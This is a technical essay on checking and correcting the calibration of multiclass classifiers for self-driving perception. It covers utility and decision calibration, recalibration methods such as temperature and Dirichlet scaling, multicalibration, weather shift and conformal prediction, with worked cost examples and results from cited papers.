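A classifier with a larger calibration error can also lead to a lower driving cost. Suppose 5% of the objects near a lane are people, all of them in one half of the objects. One classifier gives every object a 5% probability of being a person. Its calibration error is zero, and with the earlier cost table the car always brakes hard, at a cost of 20. A second classifier distinguishes the two halves but overestimates both probabilities, giving 1% where the true figure is zero and 12% where it is 10%. Its calibration error is 1.5 percentage points. The car slows down for the half without people, at a cost of 2, and brakes hard for the other half, at a cost of 20, so the average cost is 11.

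Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, ask which measures always rank classifiers by their value in some range of decisions. They consider a choice between acting and not acting, where c is the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. The best rule is to act when the probability exceeds c. A proper score then equals the average cost over all values of c, with some values weighted more heavily than others:

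- the Brier score weights every c equally;
- log-loss uses the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), which grows without limit near 0 and 1;
- accuracy counts only c = 0.5.

No set of weights gives the ECE, because the effect of one prediction on the ECE depends on the other predictions in its bin, while the loss from a decision about one object doesn't depend on the predictions for other objects.

Schneider and colleagues call all three sets of weights pathological. For driving, log-loss looks less unreasonable than the Brier score because braking thresholds are low. Log-loss gives thresholds between 0.1% and 10% about twice as much weight as those between 10% and 50%, whereas the Brier score gives the lower range a quarter as much weight as the higher one. The paper proposes choosing weights that match plausible costs and using several such measures.

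In one of its tests, a wind farm sells electricity a day ahead and pays a penalty if its forecast is wrong. The paper ranked forecasting models by each measure and by the money they earned. The median agreement between the two rankings, from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical), was −0.24 for ECE, −0.16 for log-loss and 0.16 for two of the new measures. Models with better ECE tended to earn less. But the range across repeated tests included zero for all of these measures, so the new ones were only modestly helpful.

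### Utility calibration, step by step

The most practical approach so far, which Hegazy and colleagues call utility calibration, tests only the quantity that a user of the classifier relies on. A utility is a benefit, or a loss with its sign reversed, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. It depends on the true class and the vector, since the vector may determine which action the planner takes. The test has four steps.

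1. For each input, calculate the predicted utility, v = Σ_k p_k · u(p, k). This is the average payoff the user should expect if the vector is right.
2. Record the realised utility, u(p, Y), once the true class Y is known.
3. Sort the inputs by predicted utility. For every possible interval of v, add up the differences between realised and predicted utility for the inputs inside it, and divide by the total number of inputs.
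4. Take the largest result, ignoring its sign.

In symbols, the error is

max over intervals I of | average of (u(p, Y) − v) · [v in I] |

where the square bracket is 1 if v lies in the interval and 0 if it doesn't.

The six-vector classifier shows why the intervals are needed. The cost of keeping speed was 100 for a person and 10 for an animal. From the lowest predicted cost to the highest, the actual cost differs from the prediction by +9, −9, −9, +9, +9 and −9. These differences sum to zero, so the overall average shows no error. In an interval that contains only groups B and C, they sum to −18, or −3 when divided by all six groups. On a scale where 100 counts as 1, the utility calibration error is 0.03.

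The number of classes hardly affects the test. For one utility, the sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of inputs, at the same rate for ten classes as for a thousand. If a user acts whenever the predicted utility is above some threshold, adjusting the predicted utilities without changing their order can reduce the user's average loss by at most twice the utility calibration error, so when that error is small, such adjustments can help very little.

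This guarantee means the user can rely on the predicted payoff, but the action may still be bad. The car that braked hard for animals it only needed to slow down for would have a utility calibration error of zero, because its predicted payoff was correct. Averaging can also hide rare errors, as it does in the class-wise error. An engineer could partly solve this by running the test separately on night scenes or on roads near schools.

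### Repeating the test for many utilities

The consequences of a planner's mistakes depend on speed and distance, so testing with one utility is not enough. Ideally the engineer would find the utility with the largest error in a family, but no efficient method can do this in general for rich families. Measuring the error for any one utility is much easier. When payoffs depend only on the true class, a sample whose size grows roughly in proportion to the number of classes is enough to measure the error accurately for every utility in the family.

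Hegazy and colleagues draw utilities at random, measure the error for each, and plot the share of utilities whose error lies below each level. A curve further to the left means a better calibrated classifier, and a long tail on the right means that some users would be badly misled. For an image classifier with 1,000 classes, they drew 1,500 utilities from each of two families. In one family the payoff depended on the true class, and in the other on how highly the classifier had ranked that class. The recalibration method that came first for one family came last for the other.

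Random payoffs are a poor model of driving, where hitting a person is always far worse than hitting a leaf. A developer would do better to draw payoff tables that match the speeds, distances and road users the car meets. Sampling can also miss the worst case. If one table in 1,500 reveals a dangerous error, 1,500 random draws have a 37% chance of missing it.

### Errors that cancel in a class hierarchy

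Errors at different levels of a class hierarchy can cancel even within an interval, as in the earlier example of people and animals, but the method of Futami and colleagues recovers them. Suppose the first branch separates people on foot or on bicycles from motor vehicles, and each group then splits in two. The invented numbers below are for objects that all receive the same vector.

| | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Car | Lorry |
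|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| True frequency | 30% | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Payoff for keeping speed | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The predicted payoff is −0.25 + 0 + 0.125 + 0.125 = 0, and the true average payoff is −0.30 + 0 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0, so a test that compares only payoffs detects no error.

Futami and colleagues find each branching's share of the error by holding the predicted average payoff below each branch fixed and changing only the probabilities of the branches. The predicted average payoff is −0.5 for the pedestrian and cyclist side and 0.5 for the vehicle side.

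- **Top branching:** the classifier gives pedestrians and cyclists 50% together, but the true figure is 40%. The contribution is (0.4 − 0.5) × (−0.5) + (0.6 − 0.5) × 0.5 = +0.1.
- **Pedestrian or cyclist:** the classifier expects half of this group to be pedestrians, but three quarters are. The contribution is 0.4 × (0.75 − 0.5) × (−1) = −0.1, where 0.4 is the true chance of reaching this branching.
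- **Car or lorry:** both have the same payoff, so this branching contributes nothing, and an error here wouldn't affect the decision.

The +0.1 and −0.1 cancel exactly, but both errors would still affect other parts of the car. A module that leaves extra room for anyone on foot or on a bicycle would do so too often, and a forecaster that uses the share of pedestrians among them would use 50% instead of 75%.

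The remedy, hierarchical utility calibration, uses the same intervals of predicted utility but measures each branching separately and reports the largest error, here 0.1. A classifier with full-vector calibration scores zero on this measure. If every branching has a small error, the total error is small too, but a small total error doesn't guarantee a small error at every branching. In an experiment with an artificial tree of eight classes, correcting only the totals left errors at individual branchings.

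Measuring this extra detail takes a lot of data. For one payoff and two relevant branchings, the paper's guarantee with 10,000 examples is that the measured error is within 0.21 of the true error, at 95% confidence, which is too loose to detect an error of 0.1. Narrowing that margin to 0.05 takes about 184,000 examples, although such guarantees are usually pessimistic. Engineers also have to choose the payoffs and the tree before they look at the test data. There are several sensible ways to arrange road users in a tree, and one that first separated pedestrians from everything else would divide the same error differently.

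## Correcting the whole vector after training

An engineer doesn't have to retrain a classifier that fails one of these tests. Recalibration adds a function, fitted on held-out examples, that corrects each vector the network returns. The main choice is how flexible to make this function. One with a single adjustable number needs little data but can correct only one kind of error, while one with thousands can correct many kinds but can also fit the noise in a small sample and make the vectors worse.

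### Temperature scaling: one number for every class

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number T before the softmax:

q_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The engineer picks the T that gives the lowest log-loss on the held-out examples. Values above 1 make the vectors less extreme, and values below 1 make them more extreme. The engineer can apply the same correction without the logits by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. At T = 2 this means taking square roots, so the vector (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) becomes (0.949, 0.265, 0.173), which rescales to about (0.684, 0.191, 0.125).

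If a classifier is equally overconfident about every class, this may be the only correction it needs. But the method never changes the order of the classes, so no value of T can make the third entry larger than the second.

Suppose a model predicts probabilities of 0.90 for nothing, 0.07 for an animal and 0.03 for a person, but the true frequencies are 0.90, 0.03 and 0.07. Using the cost table for keeping speed, slowing and braking hard, the planner slows down at a predicted cost of 15.2. Under the true frequencies, slowing costs 30.4 and braking hard costs 20. If every input received this vector, the temperature with the lowest log-loss would be about T = 1.05. That changes the prediction to (0.888, 0.077, 0.034), and the planner still slows down. At T = 2 it would brake hard, but only because the scaled vector overstates the chances of both an animal and a person.

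Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues found errors of this kind in a real ten-class image classifier in *Beyond temperature scaling* (2019). After temperature scaling, a statistical test at the 1% level no longer rejected top-class calibration (p = 0.017). The same kind of test did reject class-wise calibration (p < 0.0001), because the probabilities were consistently too high for one class and too low for another.

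### Vector scaling and Dirichlet calibration

Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier v_k and its own offset b_k, which makes 2K parameters for K classes:

q_k = exp(v_k z_k + b_k) / Σ_j exp(v_j z_j + b_j)

Adding a separate offset to each class's logit can reverse the order of the vector's lower entries. In the example, with the log probabilities as logits, offsets of −0.85 for animals and +0.85 for people give (0.90, 0.03, 0.07). The same offsets apply to every other vector the classifier returns, whether or not it has the same fault.

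*Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions* compares temperature scaling and vector scaling on another ten-class image classifier. Both reduced the ECE, the usual measure, from 0.035 to 0.020. However, a test of all ten class probabilities rejected calibration for the temperature-scaled vectors (p = 0.002) but not for the vector-scaled ones (p = 0.14). The miscalibration came mainly from the cat and dog classes. The test checks only for errors that a multiplier and an offset per class could correct, so passing it doesn't establish that the full vector is calibrated.

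Dirichlet calibration, which Kull and colleagues introduced, also lets the probability of one class affect the correction for another:

q_k = exp(Σ_j w_kj ln p_j + b_k) / Σ_i exp(Σ_j w_ij ln p_j + b_i)

For K classes, Dirichlet calibration has K² weights and K offsets, a total of K(K + 1) parameters. In a classifier of house-number digits, one fitted weight raised the probability of a 2 whenever the network gave a high probability to an 8, and the calibrated classifier mistook 26 fewer 2s for 8s. In driving, a similar weight could raise the pedestrian probability whenever the cyclist probability is high. Matrix scaling has the same form but uses logits instead of log-probabilities.

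| Classes | Temperature | Vector | Dirichlet or matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 20 | 110 |
| 19 | 1 | 38 | 380 |
| 100 | 1 | 200 | 10,100 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 1,001,000 |

Kull and colleagues had only 5,000 or 6,000 images for fitting, so they added a penalty that pulls the offsets and the weights between classes towards zero. They tested 14 combinations of network and dataset. In six of them the penalty reduced the weights between classes to almost zero, and in the other eight those weights improved the result. Temperature scaling had a slightly lower log-loss than Dirichlet calibration in several of the 100-class cases.

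### Isotonic regression, one class at a time

Isotonic regression doesn't assume any particular formula for the correction. For each class separately, it fits a step function g_k that never decreases and that turns a predicted probability into the frequency observed among similar predictions. Since the corrected entries no longer sum to 1, the last step rescales them:

q_k = g_k(p_k) / Σ_j g_j(p_j)

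The number of parameters isn't fixed, because each step function can have as many steps as the data support.

Rescaling can undo part of the correction. If the step functions return 0.95 for "nothing", 0.10 for "animal" and 0.05 for "person", the sum is 1.10, and dividing by it lowers the entry for "person" from 0.05 to about 0.045. In *Improving Multi-Class Calibration through Normalization-Aware Isotonic Techniques*, Arad and Rosset (2025) therefore account for the rescaling during the fit. They report lower log-loss and ECE on a range of text and image datasets.

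Isotonic regression can also return a probability of exactly zero, which is a more serious problem for driving. Suppose the 300 lowest-scoring objects in the held-out data each had a 0.33% chance of being a person, the threshold at which the car should slow down. There is a 37% chance that none of them is a person, in which case the fitted function would assign zero to every later object in that score range. An engineer can prevent this by setting a minimum probability, but the data provide little basis for choosing it.

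### Errors that all four methods miss

Isotonic regression has the most freedom in the shape of its correction but can't use the other entries in the vector, while Dirichlet calibration can use them only through a fixed formula. None of the four methods would change any vector of the six-vector classifier with class-wise calibration. Isotonic regression would leave the vectors alone because the probabilities for each class, taken on its own, already match the observed frequencies. For the other three methods, the classifier's errors cancel in every sum that the fit depends on, so leaving the vectors alone gives the lowest log-loss. Correcting those errors requires a method that can treat group A differently from group B, which has the same person entry but the opposite error.

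### Recalibrating for a limited number of actions

The algorithm of Zhao and colleagues looks for such groups directly. It aims for decision calibration for every cost table with at most K actions (K now counts actions, not classes). Any such table divides the space of vectors into at most K regions with flat borders, one for each action. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Search all such divisions for the one with the largest error. The error of a region is the length of the average difference between true classes and predicted vectors, multiplied by the region's share of the inputs. The error of a division is the sum over its regions.
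2. If the largest error is no more than a tolerance ε, stop.
3. Otherwise, add to every vector in a region the average difference for that region, and return to step 1.

On the six-vector classifier with two actions, several divisions tie for the largest error. Suppose the search picks the one that separates group A from the rest. The vector for group A moves from (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) to (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), which is correct. The other five groups together have a small opposite error, so the algorithm lowers their person entries by 0.02 and raises their animal entries by the same amount. Group B's vector becomes (0.08, 0.62, 0.30). With the two-action cost table from that example, keeping speed now has a predicted cost of 22 in group A and 14.2 in group B, while braking costs 15. The planner brakes for group A and keeps its speed only for group B, which is the best it can do with these six groups.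 The average cost falls from 16.17 to 13.67 after one round. The predicted cost of keeping speed in group B is still about twice the actual cost of 7, so the algorithm has more to correct.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the correction takes at most on the order of K/ε² rounds. Each round lowers the squared error of the vectors by at least a minimum amount, and the error can't fall below zero, so the rounds must end. In the example, the average squared distance from the true frequencies falls from 0.020 to 0.016. With a finite sample, the number of examples needed grows only polynomially with the number of actions, the number of classes and the precision required. With that many examples, the squared error of the final vectors is, with high probability, no more than a small tolerance above that of the originals. This guarantee rules out the useless solution of giving every input the same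 vector, unless the original classifier was no better than that.

Limiting the number of actions avoids the need for exponentially many data points because the algorithm never has to estimate the true frequencies for each possible vector. With ten classes, three actions divide the possible vectors into only three regions, and 30 numbers are enough to describe the borders. Divisions this simple can't closely fit chance patterns in a large sample, so the errors for all of them can be estimated accurately from the same sample.

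The worst division is still hard to find. Hegazy and colleagues cite a proof that the computation can grow exponentially with the number of classes, even for two actions. Zhao and colleagues replace the sharp borders with gradual ones and search by gradient descent, which works in practice but may miss the worst division. Their guarantee on the number of rounds assumes that the search succeeds.

### Skin lesions and ImageNet

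Neither experiment in the paper tests driving. One uses HAM10000, a set of skin images covering seven conditions, and a network with about 90% accuracy. The researchers set aside about 15% of the images for recalibration and 10% for testing, and applied temperature scaling before their own algorithm. They then drew 500 random loss tables with three actions and measured the gap between predicted and actual loss for each.

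The average and largest gaps were both smaller than with temperature scaling alone or Dirichlet calibration. The algorithm needed only about five rounds, far fewer than the guarantee allows. Accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points, and the loss from the decisions fell slightly. For a more realistic loss table, in which a hospital chooses whether to treat a patient, the actual loss was generally much higher than predicted before recalibration and almost equal to the prediction afterwards. Recalibration therefore mainly made the forecast of loss more accurate, and improved the decisions only slightly.

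The other experiment used ImageNet classifiers with between 10 and 1,000 classes. It used 40,000 images for recalibration and 10,000 for testing. The algorithm still reduced the gap at 1,000 classes, but by less. It also took more rounds and overfitted more easily. Accuracy rose by 0.3 points on average. Dirichlet calibration helped with ten classes, but its results got much worse as the number of classes grew.

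The random tables assign every combination of class and action a loss drawn from the same normal distribution. In many of them, braking for a person has a higher loss than hitting one. A good average over such tables is weak evidence of good performance on the tables a car would use, where one or two rare classes account for most of the possible loss.

### Six versions of one ImageNet classifier

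The earlier comparison of recalibration methods on an image classifier with 1,000 classes also included methods other than isotonic regression. The table gives the results, which Hegazy and colleagues presented at the AISTATS conference in 2026. Utility error is the largest gap between predicted and actual payoff across their two kinds of task. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | Utility error (× 1,000) | Class-wise error (× 10,000) | Top-class error (× 1,000) | Brier score (× 100) |
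|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 124.0 | 2.46 | 94.2 | 22.6 |
| Isotonic | 54.1 | 1.10 | 33.1 | 22.9 |
| Temperature | 45.2 | 1.26 | 30.0 | 21.8 |
| Vector | 37.4 | 1.54 | 35.1 | 22.8 |
| Dirichlet | 26.1 | 1.34 | 13.7 | 21.3 |
| Patching | 19.4 | 1.56 | 10.3 | 21.6 |

Of the five corrected versions, isotonic regression has the lowest class-wise error but the highest utility error, and its Brier score is slightly worse than the uncorrected classifier's. Patching has the lowest utility error but the highest class-wise error.

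Patching works much like the algorithm of Zhao and colleagues. It finds the task and the range of predicted payoffs with the largest gap, shifts the vectors in that range to reduce the gap, and repeats. It has the lowest utility error in the table partly because it is fitted to the same tasks that make up that error. (The paper reports a slightly higher error for patching, 22.1, which is still the lowest.) Dirichlet calibration is a close second, although it was not fitted to those tasks, and it has the best Brier score.

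Vector scaling came third on utility error. It came first for random payoffs based on the classifier's ranking but last for payoffs based on the true class, which more closely resemble the harm in a collision.

### Newer methods

Recent work has mostly tried to keep the flexibility of matrix scaling without the overfitting. In *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) apply temperature scaling and then fit a full matrix, with separate penalties on the multipliers, the offsets and the weights between classes. Each penalty grows with the number of parameters in its group and shrinks as the number of examples rises, so with little data the method stays close to temperature scaling.

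For one network with 100 classes, temperature scaling lowered the log-loss by 0.858 and the structured version by 0.869. Matrix scaling without a penalty raised it by 25.5. Dirichlet calibration raised it by 0.54, but Berta and colleagues used a fixed penalty for that method. Kull and colleagues had earlier tuned the penalties to the data for the same network, and Dirichlet calibration then gave almost the same log-loss as temperature scaling. The penalty evidently matters more than the choice of formula.

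*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison so far, covering nearly 2,000 pairs of model and dataset. It ranks methods by how much they improve the Brier score. On 20 image tasks with several classes, structured matrix scaling beat about 95% of the competing methods on average, and the uncorrected classifier beat fewer than 20%. Fitting a smooth curve for each class did about as well with three classes but already fell behind with four to six. Ordinary isotonic regression did worse than a variant that joins its steps with straight lines. The same researchers also invented structured matrix scaling, though they published their code and data.

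*CalArena* found Dirichlet calibration barely better than temperature scaling, whereas Hegazy and colleagues found it clearly better. *CalArena* ran every method with fixed settings, which may explain the difference, since Kull and colleagues recommend tuning the penalties for each dataset. Driving software often passes on probabilities without the logits. In the *CalArena* tests, using the logarithms of the probabilities in place of the logits was never significantly worse, although some papers treat vector scaling as impossible without logits.

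*h-calibration* (2025) aims to calibrate the full vector. It replaces exact calibration with an approximate version that allows a bounded error and can be learned by gradient descent, and it reports the best results to date on standard benchmarks. With many classes, though, the lower bound on testing makes full-vector calibration impractical to confirm in general.

Recalibration can't separate inputs that share a vector, so *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance* relearns part of the network's internal description of each image. On a 100-class dataset, this raised accuracy from 67.0% to 68.8% and gave a lower log-loss than Dirichlet calibration (1.125 against 1.154). Dirichlet calibration still had the best overall results on the ordinary calibration measures.

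### Tests on driving data

Only a few experiments have tested recalibration on driving data, and they mostly use methods that treat each class separately. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) corrects detectors on the KITTI dataset. The detectors returned only one score for each box, so the researchers first changed the software to recover the probabilities of the other classes. They then corrected each class with isotonic regression, added a probability for background and rescaled the result to sum to 1. Isotonic regression did better than Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters. *CalArena* found the reverse on most of its tasks, so its ranking of methods may not carry over to detectors.

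Beemelmanns and colleagues found that their detectors improved far more with a separate correction for each class than with a shared one. They also tested corrections that account for how typical an object is of the training data. In bad weather and with sensor faults, these did better than the ordinary versions in almost all cases. Kılınç and colleagues corrected their lane-change filter after training partly because engineers can refit such a correction quickly when new data arrive, which would suit a fleet of cars that collects data every day.

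These experiments scored the probabilities but did not evaluate the driving. Running a decision calibration algorithm on a driving dataset with a planner's own cost tables would be a much more direct test.

### Choosing a method

Engineers do best to start the correction from the planner's actions. If they can list its cost tables, they can correct the vectors for those tables alone, by shifting the vectors in each action's region until their average matches the true frequencies there. Five speeds and three distances give 15 tables, and three actions per table give 45 regions, which is manageable as long as each region contains enough examples of people. Each shift can move vectors into another region, so the engineers must recheck all the tables after every round. If they know only that the planner will choose among a few actions, the algorithm of Zhao and colleagues covers every table the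 planner could use, but it needs more data and a harder search.

If nobody can list all the ways other modules will use the vectors, a general correction is better, and which one to use depends mostly on the number of classes. With three classes, a smooth curve for each class is competitive. With ten to twenty, as in most driving systems, the evidence favours a full matrix with a well-chosen penalty. With hundreds, a full matrix has too many parameters for most datasets, and vector scaling with a penalty is safer.

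Whether there is enough data depends on the rarest class that matters. In the PUP dataset, 0.3% of the objects are motorcycles, so a sample of 5,000 objects would contain about 15. The sample is large enough to fit a shared temperature, but 15 motorcycles are hardly enough to fit a multiplier and an offset for their class, let alone weights that link it to every other class. Collecting extra motorcycles would help, provided the engineers reweight the sample to match the frequencies on the road. Otherwise the corrected vectors will overestimate the probability of motorcycles.

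Whichever method they choose, engineers need a further set of examples for the final comparison, since an algorithm that searches for the worst error will also find errors due to chance. On those examples, they should compare the actual loss from the planner's decisions before and after the correction, alongside log-loss or the Brier score. Temperature scaling is a sensible baseline, and the extra parameters of a more flexible method aren't worth the risk of overfitting unless they reduce the planner's loss further.

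## What calibration does not guarantee, and the alternatives

A car whose classifier has full-vector calibration could still choose the wrong action at every encounter. Calibration only guarantees that the predicted probabilities match the class frequencies across all the inputs that receive the same vector, and those inputs can differ in ways that matter for driving.

### Calibrated overall, wrong by night and by day

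A classifier might give a large group of objects a 4.1% probability of "person" and a 95.9% probability of "nothing". Half of the objects appear at night, when 8% of them are people, and half appear by day, when 0.2% are. Overall, 4.1% of the objects are people, so the vector is calibrated. The table applies the earlier costs for keeping speed, slowing and braking hard.

| Probability of a person | Keep speed | Slow down | Brake hard |
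|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted, 4.1% | 41.0 | 18.3 | 20 |
| True at night, 8% | 80.0 | 33.8 | 20 |
| True by day, 0.2% | 2.0 | 2.8 | 20 |

The planner always slows down, although it should brake hard at night and keep its speed by day. The forecast of its average loss is still accurate, because slowing down has an average loss of 18.3, but a planner given the two rates would have an average loss of only 11.0.

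Full-vector, decision and utility calibration all hold here, because each compares outcomes with the vector and uses no other information about the input. The regret is also zero, because no other rule based on this vector alone does better.

Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, call this problem grouping loss and measure it by how much the true probabilities vary among inputs that share a prediction. For choices between two actions, they derive upper and lower limits on the extra cost it causes. If the planner in the example only chooses between slowing and braking, the limits are 0.5 and 7.0, and the actual extra cost is 6.9. Grouping does the most harm near a decision threshold, and 4.1% is just below the 4.5% at which the car should brake hard. If the two true rates were 16% and 24%, hard braking would be right for both, and grouping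 would add no cost.

The researchers tested the theory on language models that detect hate speech, using 14 datasets. Their estimate of the total extra loss from miscalibration and grouping was a good predictor of how much each model would gain from further training (r² = 0.83), while ordinary calibration errors were poor predictors. Isotonic regression improved decisions more than newer recalibration methods, and the larger gains came from methods that also used the input. These were yes-or-no decisions about text, so the sizes of the gains may not carry over to driving.

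### Costs that depend on the scene

*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) notes that calibration measures and loss functions typically leave out the input. Decision calibration does too. This matters in driving because speed, distance and the kind of road affect the loss from an action and can also be related to the classifier's errors.

Suppose the car meets the night-time objects on fast country roads and the daytime ones in slow town traffic, where the earlier low-speed costs apply. For a 4.1% chance of a person, slowing has the lowest predicted cost at both speeds. That cost is 18.3 at high speed and 4.4 at low speed, an average of 11.3. The actual costs are 33.8 and 2.1, an average of 18.0. The classifier's probabilities would accurately predict the average cost under either cost table if the car used that table everywhere, but the car uses the high-speed table mainly where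 people are more common than predicted. The prediction would also be accurate if the car met the same mix of night and day objects at both speeds.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that handling costs that depend directly on the input would require guarantees for many groups of inputs. They expect this to be much harder for complex inputs such as images, unless the designer restricts how the cost can depend on the input.

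### Calibration within groups

The remedy is multicalibration, which requires the probabilities to be right within each of a list of groups as well as overall:

P(Y = k | p, input in group g) = p_k, for every class k and every group g

The groups may overlap, so an object can belong to both "night" and "country road". *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced the idea to protect against discrimination, for example in predictions of loan repayment. With "night" and "day" as groups, the classifier in the example would have to return 8% at night and 0.2% by day, and the planner would then choose correctly in both cases. The original algorithm repeatedly looks for a group where the probabilities are wrong and corrects them there. It inspired the decision calibration algorithm of Zhao and colleagues.

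Calibrating within groups takes more data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that, for yes-or-no outcomes, reaching a calibration error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² examples without groups, and 1/ε³ if the number of groups can grow as ε shrinks. For an error of 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this is 10,000 examples without groups and a million with them. A short, fixed list of groups needs fewer. Four yes-or-no properties, such as night, rain, motorway and school zone, divide the inputs into at most 16 cells, and calibrating each cell separately would take about 160,000 examples. Ten properties give up to 1,024 cells and require about 10 million examples, so splitting the data this way soon takes more examples than multicalibration.

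The error in this theorem also weights each group by its size. If heavy snow makes up less than 1% of the data, the probabilities in snow can be completely wrong even when the error is only 0.01. A team that cares about snow would do better to collect thousands of snowy examples and check them separately. Rare classes require even more examples. By the earlier rule of about 100 people per estimate, checking the 0.2% daytime rate takes about 50,000 daytime objects.

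Multicalibration also has practical drawbacks. The best known methods in the theorem's setting produce randomised predictors, which can return different probabilities for the same input. This is awkward for engineers who want to reproduce a car's mistakes. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) shows that measuring a predictor's multicalibration error can take more computation than learning a multicalibrated predictor. Ordinary methods are sometimes good enough. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites experiments in which models with standard calibration did better within groups than models for which data had been held back for a separate multicalibration step.

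Engineers also have to name the groups or a family of rules that defines them. Utility calibration can account for groups in the same way, and Futami and colleagues include weights for them in their version. But if people are unusually common near a stadium after a match and no group captures this, averaging still hides the error.

### When conditions change

A change in where or when the car drives can break calibration even if the classifier stays the same. If the operator in the example starts to run its cars only at night, a predicted 4.1% corresponds to an actual frequency of 8%. A classifier calibrated within each group would stay calibrated within each group, because this change affects only how often each group appears. It may not stay calibrated in snow that was absent from the data, or with a new camera that makes pedestrians look different.

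Beemelmanns and colleagues tested recalibrated detectors under simulated bad weather and sensor faults. With a separate isotonic curve for each class, the calibration error rose from 3.0% to 7.4% for their camera detector and from 1.9% to 7.1% for their lidar detector. Both errors were still well below those of the uncorrected detectors in the same conditions. Accounting for how typical each object was of the training data reduced the camera detector's error only slightly, to 7.2%. This helped more when the camera detector was trained and recalibrated in Boston and tested in Singapore, reducing the error from 5.1% to 3.6%.

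In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors only on clear daytime scenes and tested them, without adaptation, on a second dataset recorded in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. The table gives the ECE for three of the detectors.

| Detector | Clear day | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
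| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.244 | 0.284 | 0.237 | 0.256 |
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.531 | 0.548 | 0.539 | 0.579 |

DETR was inaccurate even on clear days, so its figures may partly reflect poor training. YOLO11m's results are more worrying because its calibration error was lowest at night, when it found only 36% of the pedestrians, compared with 55% in clear daytime scenes. Calibration error doesn't count missed objects, so it can fall while the detector misses more people.

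Calibration is hard to repair after conditions change because the usual methods need labelled examples from the new conditions. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors in unfamiliar conditions, adds that calibration errors can differ by class, and that calibration can get worse even when developers make the network's internal features match across conditions.

*Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) found that combining several networks made the labelling of corrupted images more accurate but did not reliably correct the probabilities. Recalibration can also make the labels worse. On heavily corrupted Cityscapes images, one method that could alter the top class changed 11.1% of the labels and scored 57.7 out of 100 for overlap with the true segments, while a method that always kept the top class scored 68.2. The two methods differ in other ways,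 but the result is a reason for caution about flexible corrections of the whole probability vector.

Results from image classification are more encouraging. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) found that adding pictures of objects outside the listed classes to the recalibration data improved calibration under shift, even when those pictures looked nothing like the ordinary ones. Adding about a tenth as many of these pictures as ordinary ones worked well for most methods and datasets.

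### Objects outside the class list

If a classifier's only classes are "person", "animal" and "nothing", all its probabilities for a mattress in the road go to wrong answers, as with the flock of sheep in the earlier example. The planner's cost table has no entry for a mattress either. A calibration test won't reveal the problem if the test data contain no such objects. Adding an "other" class helps, but its probability is calibrated only for the mix of odd objects in the data.

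Corbière's thesis, *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022), described networks as overconfident in unfamiliar situations, where they ought to abstain. Researchers have since developed many detectors for unknown objects. One approach, described in *Open-World Semantic Segmentation with Sensitivity Modeling* (2026), compares the network's features for each pixel with a typical example of every known class and treats a large distance as a sign of something new. On RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 road images, the best method listed in *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) catches 95% of the unknown pixels while wrongly flagging 2.1% of the rest. That could still mean about 20,000 false alarms in an image of a million pixels. The paper's own method needs no extra training but wrongly flags 62% of the ordinary pixels at the same detection rate.

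These detectors usually produce a score or a label. *DriveOSS* (2026), a lidar benchmark, labels a point "outlier" if its anomaly score exceeds a fixed threshold, and otherwise keeps one of 19 ordinary labels. But to weigh a possible mattress against a possible shadow, a planner would need the probability that the object is unknown, and that probability would also have to be calibrated.

### Sets of classes in place of probabilities

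Conformal prediction replaces the probability vector with a set of classes that contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. The engineer takes held-out objects, looks up the probability the classifier gave each one's true class, and finds a threshold that at least 95% of those probabilities reach, with a small correction for sample size. For a new object, the set contains every class whose probability reaches that threshold. The chosen rate holds even if the classifier is badly calibrated, provided the new objects come from the same conditions as the held-out ones.

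But the set doesn't give the planner a probability for each class in it. In the night and day example, the set {nothing} meets a 95% target because it contains the true class 95.9% of the time. A planner that trusted the set would keep its speed, at an average cost of 41. With a 99% target, the set becomes {nothing, person}, and a planner that guarded against the worst class in it would brake hard every time, at an average cost of 20. Slowing down, which the original vector led to, has a lower average cost than either. The guarantee, like calibration, also holds only on average, and at night the set {nothing} contains the true class only 92% of the time.

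A related method, conformal risk control, limits the share of objects that a detector misses. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, applied it to a detector's score threshold. With n held-out images, a limit of α and an average missed share of R on those images, they choose the highest threshold for which

n/(n + 1) · R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

With 100 held-out images and a limit of 20%, the detector may miss at most 19.2% on those images. The 0.8-point margin allows for chance differences between those images and the next one.

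A threshold set on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night, above the 20% limit. Using a separate threshold for each condition brought the miss rate back within the limit, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image at night. In real photographs of fog, rain, snow and sand, separate thresholds produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

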